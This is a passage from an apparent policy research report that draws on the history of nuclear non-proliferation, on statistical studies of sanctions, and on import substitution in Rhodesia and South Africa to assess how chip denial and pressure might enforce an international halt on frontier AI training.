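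In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from its main restrictions. India put its civil reactors under inspection but kept its weapons and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered unequal. A chronology by NTI, an American non-proliferation group, records a new cooperation agreement between India and Canada in 2010. The suppliers had settled for far less than they wanted, 34 years after India's 1974 test. This is a discouraging precedent for a coalition that hopes to keep up pressure until a state gives in.

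### Pakistan

Pakistan sought a bomb because of its defeat by India in 1971, when it lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the war, gathered the country's leading scientists at Multan in January 1972 and told them that Pakistan would build one. No supplier had yet cut Pakistan off. When India exploded its device two years later, the American deputy secretary of state, Kenneth Rush, predicted that this might provoke Pakistan into a crash programme of its own, and he did not cite technology denial as a reason.

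At the end of 1974 Pakistan signed a contract for a French reprocessing plant at Chashma, which could have separated plutonium from the used fuel of its Canadian-supplied reactor in Karachi. Canada had stopped nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan by early 1977, according to a summary of British diplomatic files, *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023). The same summary reports that France was already willing to cancel the contract but thought Pakistan unlikely to agree before its elections in March. France withdrew in 1978. By then the French company had handed over a large amount of design information, which became the basis for later construction, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Pakistan's Chashma Plutonium Separation Plant Possibly Operational*.

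Pakistan tried to finish the plant alone. Documents collected by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, describe a secret effort to buy the missing technology. Declassified American records published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, describe difficulty moving the project forward. Serious construction resumed only many years later, so denial delayed Pakistan's plutonium route by decades.

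Pakistan reached the bomb sooner by enriching uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company that supplied a European enrichment consortium, and he came home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of firms that made the parts. The French cancellation left Pakistan relying on centrifuges but did not cause the turn to them, since Khan was building an enrichment programme by 1976, two years before France withdrew. His buyers ordered parts with both civilian and nuclear uses from many companies in Europe and North America. The CIA and the State Department learned only in 1978 how quickly the plant was advancing, according to later records from the National Security Archive.

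Western governments then tried to restrict the supply of parts. Britain planned to control exports of inverters, which regulate the current that drives centrifuge motors. Its officials expected resentment, and the summary of one of their papers, *Page 121 from FCO 372113* (2023), describes a plan to limit the damage by presenting the measure to Pakistan as a general control on inverters for centrifuges. American officials hoped export controls would delay the programme and raise its cost, but did not think they would stop it.

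It is hard to tell how much export controls slowed Pakistan's programme. British officials estimated in 1978 that Pakistan could have enough material for a single device by 1981 at the earliest, as summarised in *Page 135 from FCO 372113* (2023). Pakistan probably reached that point a few years later, in the early to mid-1980s. But an "earliest" date assumes that nothing goes wrong, and new centrifuge plants nearly always have problems, so the gap could be the result of export controls or of ordinary engineering difficulties. Outside help also sped up the programme, since China is widely reported to have given Pakistan a weapon design.

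Pressure on Pakistan was never steady. The United States cut off most aid in April 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment plant. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered a $3.2 billion aid package while Pakistan kept running its centrifuges. It cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India. Pakistan never faced years of unbroken sanctions that would end if it stopped its programme, so its case provides little evidence about whether such pressure would have worked. It does suggest that how long a coalition keeps up pressure can depend on its other interests.

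Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that controls on technology have lost much of their force because the basic centrifuge, a 1960s design, is simple enough for developing countries to make. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article, relays his view that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and that 14 countries acquired centrifuges. The old design is still enough for a bomb programme, but an AI programme that wants to match the leaders needs the newest chips, which are far harder to make, so denial should work for longer against AI. But a halt sets a fixed limit, and as better algorithms allow older chips to reach it, AI could come to resemble the centrifuge case.

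### Iran

Iran's nuclear plans began with Western help. In the 1970s the shah wanted 20 power reactors with a total capacity of 23,000 megawatts. His atomic energy organisation signed contracts with France and the West German firm Kraftwerk Union, and in 1978 it signed an initial contract for eight American reactors. The organisation also wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel itself. The revolution of 1979 ended most of this, partly because the new government cancelled projects that it thought expensive and too dependent on the West.

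When Iran returned to nuclear power in the 1980s, suppliers refused to help. Kraftwerk Union would not finish the reactor it had begun at Bushehr. The United States had stopped supplying fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, and France would not deliver enriched uranium from a plant in which the shah had invested. American diplomats also persuaded other countries to drop sales, and in 1997 China gave up plans to build Iran a plant for converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Russia, however, agreed in 1995 to complete Bushehr.

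In 1987 Iran bought centrifuge designs and sample parts from A. Q. Khan's network. It did not declare its enrichment work, and inspectors learned the extent of it only after an opposition group exposed a plant at Natanz in 2002. An IAEA report of November 2003 concluded that Iran had concealed the work for 18 years. Iranian officials say that blocked purchases forced them into secrecy. That is partly plausible, because suppliers had refused open requests for reactor fuel. But denial explains why Iran used a black-market supplier better than it explains why Iran wanted a weapon. Iran was at war with Iraq, which had invaded in 1980 and was attacking it with chemical weapons, and the IAEA later found evidence of organised work on nuclear weapons up to 2003.

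Khan was selling machines that Pakistan had learned to make while under denial itself, and he later supplied Libya and North Korea as well. *Beyond Nonproliferation* (Ellis, 2001) examines a similar pattern in the trade in missiles and weapons technology, where supply from Russia, China and North Korea largely escapes traditional controls. The controls may still slow these programmes or make them more expensive, but a holdout that a coalition fails to stop can become a supplier to the next one.

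Iran took 19 years after the purchase from Khan to produce its first reactor-grade enriched uranium, in April 2006. The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council that February, and the first UN sanctions followed in December. The number of installed centrifuges then rose from a few hundred to about 19,000 by 2013. This rise doesn't by itself show that sanctions provoked Iran to expand. Iran had planned a large increase before the sanctions, since it had already built halls at Natanz for some 50,000 machines.

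Iran's move to enrich uranium to 20% followed directly from a failed fuel deal. In 2009 Iran asked for new fuel for the Tehran research reactor, which used uranium enriched to nearly 20%. Negotiators proposed that Iran send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad and receive finished fuel in return. The swap fell through, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20% itself, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran may have welcomed the excuse to enrich further, but the swap would have removed that excuse.

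### The 2015 agreement and its end

Among these cases, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015 is the best example of conditional pressure. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67%, its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and the centrifuges running at Natanz to 5,060. It also agreed to remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and to accept much wider inspections. The IAEA verified in January 2016 that Iran had taken the first steps, and the other parties then lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that the agreement lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. Many of the limits were due to expire after ten or fifteen years.

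Supporters of sanctions credit Iran's agreement to limit its nuclear programme to the measures of 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and American banking sanctions deterred other buyers. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, and in 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief. But the United States also eased its terms that year, accepting a small enrichment programme under inspection after long insisting that Iran stop enriching altogether. It is doubtful that either the sanctions or the easier terms would have been enough alone.

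The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. President Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its allies in the region. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year. It exceeded the stock limit in July 2019 and then broke the others in stages. In December 2020, days after gunmen killed the scientist who had led Iran's former weapons work, its parliament passed a law requiring uranium enrichment to 20%. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, less than a week after sabotage at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

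Iran after 2018 is the strongest evidence in the four cases that pressure can speed up a programme. The government and the technology were the same before and after 2018, but the pressure changed. In terms of the previous section's model, Iran had accepted the burden of complying and the United States had then brought the penalty back, so Iran had much less reason to believe the next promise. But the agreement had left Iran with working centrifuges and the knowledge to build better ones, which made a quick return possible. Iran also moved in small public steps, apparently to bargain for sanctions relief, which is slower than a crash programme would be.

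Before June 2025 the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel's attacks began. In November 2026 it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

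The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, almost certainly reducing its ability to enrich. As a result of the attacks, the IAEA also lost its view of the programme. According to the Persian text of the agency's 13 November 2026 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (*Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026)), the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November, the same day the IAEA's board passed a new resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium stocks.

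A second war began on 28 February 2026, and in September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In November, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the board that the agency had lacked continuous knowledge of the uranium at the damaged sites for about 18 months (Mehr News Agency, *Grossi Takes a Position against Iran Again*). He could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether its nuclear effort has risen or fallen.

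Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president kept threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The claim may be an excuse, but it fits Schelling's point that a threat must come with an assurance that compliance will avert it. Iran's inspected sites were among those bombed, and inspectors would now be reporting on the sites that remain.

### North Korea

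North Korea received a small research reactor from the Soviet Union in the 1960s and then built a larger one at Yongbyon, which started in 1986. It copied the design from published information about British reactors, so export controls had little to block. Pyongyang joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 to obtain Soviet power reactors that never arrived. Its security then worsened sharply when the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and soon collapsed, ending the aid and cheap oil that North Korea depended on.

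In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused further inspections and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1994 the United States considered a strike on Yongbyon. The crisis ended that October with the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze the Yongbyon reactor, its reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction, and IAEA inspectors monitored the sites. The United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were ready.

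The freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme held for eight years. North Korea never completed its two larger reactors, which American officials had expected to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Meanwhile, it secretly bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network. The United States also fell behind on the power reactors it had promised in return for the freeze. They were due in 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

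In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running an enrichment programme, and in November Washington and its partners stopped shipping it fuel oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then reprocessed about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been stored under inspection since 1994, which gave it enough plutonium for several bombs within months. It carried out its first test in October 2006, just under four years after the oil shipments stopped.

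Critics of the Bush administration argue that it gave up a working freeze on plutonium over an enrichment programme that was years from producing anything. Its defenders reply that North Korea had been cheating and would eventually have had a bomb. Both can be right, because enrichment would probably have been slower. Outsiders saw no enrichment plant until November 2010, when North Korea showed one to Siegfried Hecker, a visiting American scientist. The stored fuel rods made the quick test possible. Members of an AI halt that kept their chips in storage could restart just as quickly if the agreement collapsed. That is a reason for MIRI's draft to require a withdrawing state to give up its large clusters.

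The UN imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them after later ones, so at this stage the tests were mostly causing the sanctions. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council went much further, banning exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and capping oil imports. North Korea still carried out three of its six tests in those two years. The last, in September 2017, had an estimated yield above 100 kilotons, compared with less than one kiloton for the first. By then North Korea had also tested missiles that could probably reach the United States.

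The sanctions damaged North Korea's economy, which the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimated shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. At a summit with Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for lifting the main sanctions of the previous three years. Washington wanted more, and the talks failed. Kim's offer suggests that severe sanctions gave North Korea a reason to negotiate, though only after it had a deterrent and could risk negotiating. It had told its people for years that Iraq and Libya showed what happens to governments without one. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

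### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

Iraq's nuclear effort grew far faster than its capability. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), the programme then grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought its leading physicist back from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq still had no weapon when the Gulf War began in 1991.

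Scholars disagree about the strike's effects. Reiter thinks it gained little, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium and French technicians would probably have noticed any attempt. He also reports Jeremy Tamsett's opposing argument that the strike forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, which proved too difficult to finish in time. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), drawing on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds some truth in both views. She argues that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade later. Iraqi scientists expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, but the war and the inspections that followed ended the programme first.

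A bombing raid is a much harsher shock than an export control, so Iraq's surge is a poor guide to what chip denial alone would provoke. It is more relevant to the later stages of the halt proposals, which allow strikes on data centres.

### What denial can and cannot explain

India and Pakistan had decided on nuclear explosions before the main denials, North Korea had separated plutonium before the aid stopped, and Iran was at war with a neighbour. These states wanted a bomb for security reasons. Denial more often affected how they pursued one, with India copying reactors and Pakistan and Iran buying parts on the black market.

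Pressure failed on these four states, so looking only at them makes denial seem weaker than it was. South Korea agreed to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s but gave it up in 1976 under American pressure. Taiwan shut down its weapons work in 1988, also at Washington's insistence. Both depended on the United States for their defence and could lose more by defying it than they would gain from a bomb. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, finds across many countries that common coercive tactics risk proliferation more than they encourage its reversal, but four histories are too few to examine that result closely.

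Each milestone in the table is the next important technical step after the denial. The steps differ in difficulty, so the numbers of years can't be compared across rows.

| State | Denial | Change in effort | Years to the next capability milestone | How far denial explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Canadian cut-off from 1974; NSG controls from 1975 | More work on home-built reactors; no crash weapons programme | 11, to the Dhruva reactor in 1985; 24, to the weapons tests of 1998 | Much of the delay in nuclear power; little of the timing of the weapons tests |
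| Pakistan | Canadian cut-off by early 1977; French cancellation in 1978; later controls on centrifuge parts | Rose from 1972, before the denial; more reliance on centrifuges after 1978 | Roughly 5 to 8 from 1978, to enough enriched uranium for a bomb | The long delay on the plutonium route; little of the decision to build a bomb |
| Iran, to 2015 | Reactor and fuel deals blocked from 1979 | Covert enrichment from the mid-1980s | 27, to reactor-grade uranium in 2006 | Part of the delay and of the turn to covert suppliers; the war with Iraq matters as well |
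| Iran, from 2018 | American sanctions restored in breach of the 2015 agreement | Limits broken in stages from 2019 | 3, to 60% enrichment in 2021 | Most of the acceleration, together with sabotage and the killing of a scientist |
| North Korea | Fuel oil stopped in 2002; UN sanctions from 2006 | Inspectors expelled and plutonium production resumed within weeks | 4, to the first test in 2006; 11 from the first sanctions, to the large test of 2017 | The timing of the restart; little of the wish for a bomb, which was older |

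## Statistical studies of sanctions and nuclear proliferation

Political scientists have compared nearly all states over several decades, including those that never tried to build a bomb, to find out how many gave in to denial.

### Why imposed sanctions look useless

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions prevent many nuclear programmes but rarely stop one that has begun. Leaders weigh the likely penalty before they start, and those whose countries have a lot to lose hold back if they believe the threat. The states that go ahead are therefore mostly the ones that sanctions hurt least. This is a selection effect, meaning that the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from the ones they can't.

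An invented example with ten states shows how misleading the record can be. Every state wants a bomb, and each starts a programme if the bomb's value to it exceeds the harm it expects from sanctions.

| State | Value of a bomb | Expected cost of sanctions | Actual cost of sanctions | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 60 | Never starts |
| B | 25 | 50 | 50 | Never starts |
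| C | 30 | 70 | 70 | Never starts |
| D | 40 | 80 | 80 | Never starts |
| E | 50 | 60 | 60 | Never starts |
| F | 55 | 90 | 90 | Never starts |
| G | 60 | 30 | 30 | Starts and continues |
| H | 70 | 20 | 20 | Starts and continues |
| I | 80 | 40 | 40 | Starts and continues |
| J | 60 | 50 | 75 | Starts, then gives up |

Suppose ten states would all start and continue nuclear weapons programmes without a threat of sanctions, but only three continue under that threat. An analyst who looks only at imposed sanctions sees four cases and one success, a rate of 25%, even though the threat prevented or ended seven of the ten programmes.

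The same record could also make sanctions look more effective than they were. If A to F had never wanted a bomb, the analyst would still see four cases and one success, but the threat would have ended only one programme. The list of sanctioned states would be the same in both scenarios, so Miller needed a comparison that could distinguish them.

### Miller's test and its rivals

The American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid, under certain conditions, to states trading in enrichment and reprocessing technology. Miller used this timing to test whether the threat deters. If it does, fewer states should pursue weapons after the laws passed, and the fall should be concentrated among states that depend on the United States. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions episodes. In his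 doctoral thesis, finished the same year, Miller (2014) reports that dependent states were less likely to pursue weapons once the laws were in place, and that this largely accounts for the worldwide decline in new programmes.

*Stopping the Bomb* (2018) measures a country's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the American troops stationed there. In a roundtable on the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points to its count of sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way, which succeeded in three of 22 cases, about 14%. If we treat these as independent trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 35%.

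Miller allows that imposed sanctions can work in two exceptional cases. A state may have thought sanctions unlikely, as South Korea and Taiwan did when they began their programmes before the American laws. Or the sanctions may cost the state more than it expected, for instance because many countries join in when it had prepared only for American measures. State J in the table is an example of the second case.

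The main difficulty with Miller's result is that several other things changed in the 1970s. Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, so close to the American laws that it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Miller replies that his result survives when he accounts for which states had ratified the treaty, and that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976. But Pakistan and South Africa had not joined the treaty, so their programmes are weak evidence of how far it restrains its members. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, gives the treaty regime more of the credit.

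In the same roundtable, Julia Macdonald raises the similar problem that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s. Miller has a better answer to this one. Export controls applied to buyers in general, and the Soviet Union belonged to the group too, so controls alone would not explain why no country firmly aligned with Washington has started a programme since the late 1970s while several others have. American troops could also explain the pattern, because they protect a country as well as making it dependent, and a protected country has less need for a bomb. But many of those troops were there before the laws, so they are unlikely to have caused a change that came afterwards.

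Sarkar, who later published a history of India's programme, doubts that the threat was as steady as Miller's theory requires. President Carter waived the rules to let fuel go to India, and Washington made an exception for Pakistan during the Afghan war. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but considers it much firmer than before 1964. If Sarkar is right, a consistent threat could deter more than Miller estimates, or the decline could have had other causes.

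Miller measures whether a state pursues weapons, not how hard or how fast it works on them. The 19 cases in which sanctions failed could therefore include programmes that slowed down, continued as before or sped up. Petrovics's 2018 finding that coercion often risks more proliferation is more directly relevant, and *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) proposes further research on the unintended dangers of these policies as well as their successes. Miller's statistics are good evidence that threats discourage new programmes, but they can't show whether pressure speeds up existing ones.

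### Whether foreign help makes a bomb more likely

Research on the effects of foreign help also provides indirect evidence about denial, but the first statistical studies paid it little attention. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke studied states between 1939 and 1992 and separated their willingness to build a bomb from their opportunity to do so. They found that security threats and technological capacity made states more likely to start programmes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one, though the treaty had no clear effect on proliferation worldwide. Another selection effect weakens the finding about members, because states with no interest in a bomb lose little by joining.

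Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, added sensitive foreign assistance to the analysis, such as weapon designs or help with enrichment and reprocessing plants, for the years 1945 to 2000. He found that states which received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, as were states above a certain level of industrial development. Kroenig argues that proliferation depends more on which states can get the bomb than on which ones want it.

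Foreign help works in several ways, according to Kroenig. A proven design lets engineers skip years of development, and foreign technicians bring practical skill that nobody can learn from drawings. Centrifuge cylinders spin at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often crash them. Help also saves money and shortens the time a state spends under foreign pressure. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and by the time American intelligence understood how far the programme had come, Washington had few ways left to stop it. This shorter period of pressure would matter to a halt coalition, because a state that gets help from another holdout could finish its programme before the coalition had agreed on a response.

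Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in Kroenig's period, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. With so few cases, how each country is classified matters a great deal. According to Kroenig, Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help but never found a supplier. In Saunders and colleagues, Miller lists Egypt among seven states that received enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980, along with Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq and Brazil. Of those seven, only Israel and Pakistan built a bomb. Kroenig and Miller probably differ over how much technology counts as help.

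Suppliers also choose whom to help. In related research, Kroenig found that states tend to give sensitive assistance to countries with which they share an enemy. A country with a dangerous enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb, so some of the apparent effect of help may be the effect of the threat. In China's case, the Soviet Union supplied parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1958 to 1960 and then withdrew its experts. China tested a bomb four years later, in a project code-named 596 after the year and month in which Moscow had refused it a prototype. The Soviet parts helped, and the refusal seems to have strengthened Chinese resolve, but there is no way to measure how much each mattered.

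Researchers also disagree about whether civilian nuclear assistance leads to weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that states which received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. One objection is that governments may seek civilian agreements because they are already considering a bomb. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* instead concludes that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons, because such programmes attract monitoring and other countries can withdraw their support.

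Both could be right, since an agreement may involve only training or a small research reactor, while a power programme needs fuel and parts for decades. If so, a halt coalition would do better to offer members things they must keep receiving, such as time on monitored chips, than knowledge they can take with them if they leave.

### Kemp's objection to controls on supply

Kemp based his argument about centrifuges, mentioned earlier in connection with Pakistan, on the history of the technology in twenty countries. MIT News reported his conclusion that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge development. The main reason is that a centrifuge plant requires few resources. The wartime American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to a passage from Kemp's article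 quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million in 2014 dollars. Kemp therefore wants policy to do more to address states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

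The historical record also contains evidence against Kemp's argument, some of it in his own work. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes the chain of transfers from the Netherlands through Pakistan to Khan's customers. Pakistan and the states it supplied used foreign designs when they could get them, which suggests that the help was useful even if they could eventually have managed without it. Kroenig notes that Iraq, by contrast, tried centrifuges and several other enrichment methods without success between 1981 and 1991 before settling on electromagnetic separation.

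Kemp's evidence also has a gap like the one Miller found in research on sanctions. A history of countries that developed centrifuges omits any country that never tried because it thought it couldn't get the parts. Miller shares some of Kemp's doubts, and thinks export controls do little unless sanctions back them up. But he credits American pressure and the Nuclear Suppliers Group with eventually stopping European governments from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and he knows of no clear case of such a sale after 1980.

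Most of the disagreement disappears if the question is about delay. Kroenig's data cover whether states acquired a bomb by 2000, and Kemp's history is about whether they could build one machine without permission. A control that delays a programme by eight years without stopping it could look like a failure to Kemp but still satisfy a coalition that needs a delay of five years.

### Programmes that stalled through bad management

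Jacques Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012) counts seven countries that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven built a bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that started after 1970, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average.

Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to management. In many of the later states, leaders distrusted professional institutions, interfered with scientists and rewarded loyalty over competence, so their engineers worked badly. Because his evidence is a small count and detailed case histories, he can't fully rule out that supplier controls caused the slowdown instead. Suppliers began coordinating those controls in the mid-1970s, just as programmes were becoming slower. The later states were also poorer on average.

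If Hymans is right, money and political priority can be a poor guide to results, because a crash programme in a badly run state mostly produces more interference. Pressure would therefore do little to raise or lower such a state's capability. This offers little reassurance about China, whose bomb programme Hymans treats as a success.

Later work gives reason to doubt the older estimates. In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested many proposed causes and found that most did little to predict which states would seek weapons. Bradley Smith and William Spaniel's 2020 dataset combines many observed nuclear activities into a yearly estimate of each state's proficiency. This comes closer to measuring capability than a record of whether a programme exists, and could help show whether sanctioned states advanced more slowly than similar ones. Bell et al. (2023)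 still credit sanctions with deterring states from starting programmes, but their policy article adds no new test.

### How far the results apply to an AI halt

A coerced AI halt would leave a similarly misleading record. Governments that quietly dropped plans for large training runs would attract little attention, while defiant ones would stay in the news, so the public would judge the policy by the states that resisted it. Supporters could make the opposite mistake and claim credit for restraining states that had never planned to train frontier models. The coalition could reduce both problems by publishing a forecast of which states would approach the computing limit, and when, before it applied any pressure.

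Miller's most encouraging result is about states that had not started a nuclear weapons programme. Most of the likely holdouts from a joint US-Chinese halt are at a similar stage with AI. China already has an AI programme, so if it stayed outside an American-led halt, the 22 cases of imposed sanctions would be the better comparison. A coalition could not count on surprising Beijing, which has faced chip controls since 2022, though the number of countries that joined in might still surprise it.

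Deterrence may also be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon earns a country no money, but a large AI model might earn a great deal, so a government gives up more by not starting. This raises the value in the table's second column, and some of states A to F would become like G.

A state that only buys its chips abroad also has much less to fear from losing the seller's goodwill than South Korea and Taiwan had from losing American protection. But nuclear buyers in the 1970s could turn from American suppliers to French or German ones, whereas nearly all advanced AI chips pass through a few firms. A halt coalition would therefore be less able than the United States was to punish a state but, for at least some years, more able to withhold what that state needs.

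Andrew Coe argues in the roundtable on Miller's book that inducements failed to stop the French and Pakistani nuclear programmes because both states expected to receive the benefits whether or not they stopped. Offering chips as a reward for joining an AI halt would fail in the same way if states outside it could get the same chips through smugglers or cheap rentals. Miller (2019) recommends giving states that comply prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, which may mean also lifting sanctions imposed for other reasons. For China, that could require Washington to give up chip controls that it adopted for military purposes.

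## Import substitution in sanctioned economies

A bomb programme can succeed with a few well-chosen machines, but a national AI programme needs an industry that can supply it with chips year after year. A holdout that loses its foreign chips would have to try to replace them with domestic ones, a strategy known as import substitution. Sanctioned economies have tried this many times, with very uneven results.

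### Rhodesia after 1965

In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule, and Britain and the United Nations imposed economic sanctions in response. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used the case to attack what he called the naive theory of sanctions, in which economic pain breaks up a government's support. He described three ways a country can adapt: people learn to do without some goods, local firms make substitutes for others, and traders get the rest through third countries or smugglers. He also thought pressure could unite people behind their government, at least at first.

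Galtung published less than 18 months after the declaration, too early to know whether the adaptation would last. Rhodesia's exports fell by 36% in 1966, and quotas cut its imports by 27%. But the government also stopped companies from moving money out of the country, and much of that money went into new factories. Rhodesian firms went from making about 600 products to about 6,000. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) argued that the blockade had helped the country develop. They borrowed Andre Gunder Frank's idea that poor countries industrialise in spurts when wars or depressions loosen the hold of rich ones, and treated sanctions as another such shock.

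Later economic historians give sanctions less credit for Rhodesia's industrial growth. Roger Riddell, who studied Rhodesian manufacturing, concluded that the main wave of import substitution came before 1965. He attributed 61% of manufacturing growth between 1964 and 1978 to rising domestic demand and only 30% to import substitution. The usual version of this calculation counts import substitution only when the imported share of a market falls, so it may miss firms that grew because sanctions kept foreign rivals out. Still, his findings suggest that sanctions mostly helped an industry that already existed.

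Rhodesia never faced a full blockade. *Manufacturing in Colonial Zimbabwe, 1890-1979* (2022) describes sanctions as piecemeal, and South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique kept trading with Rhodesia. Oil companies, including Shell and BP, helped get fuel into the country. *'Propping up the rebellion'* (Gwande, 2025) presents big business as essential to white rule in these years.

Rhodesia's adaptation did not last. The country still imported its oil and most of its machinery, and it was so short of foreign currency that factories kept using old equipment. The economy grew quickly until about 1974, then shrank as oil prices rose, the guerrilla war spread and newly independent Mozambique closed its border. White rule ended with a settlement in London in December 1979. Galtung correctly predicted that Rhodesia would adapt, but the adaptation depended on factories built before the sanctions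 and on neighbouring countries that ignored them.

### South Africa's arms industry

In the early 1960s the UN asked its members to stop arming South Africa, and in November 1977 it made the embargo mandatory. By then the government had spent over a decade preparing. It set up an arms production board in 1964 and a state arms corporation in 1968, and merged the two in 1977 to form Armscor. According to a Federation of American Scientists account, the industry began earlier, with six factories that Britain had helped to establish. Armscor also drew on private vehicle and electronics firms. According to a government white paper published by Polity, it deliberately avoided duplicating what these firms could already do. Armscor developed and integrated weapons, while the firms supplied materials, parts and often complete products.

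South Africa produced arms in large volume. The CIA's 1983 report *South Africa* described Armscor as one of the country's largest industrial groups, with assets of about $1.2 billion, and said it met most of the armed forces' needs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the country was nearly self-sufficient in arms by 1989.

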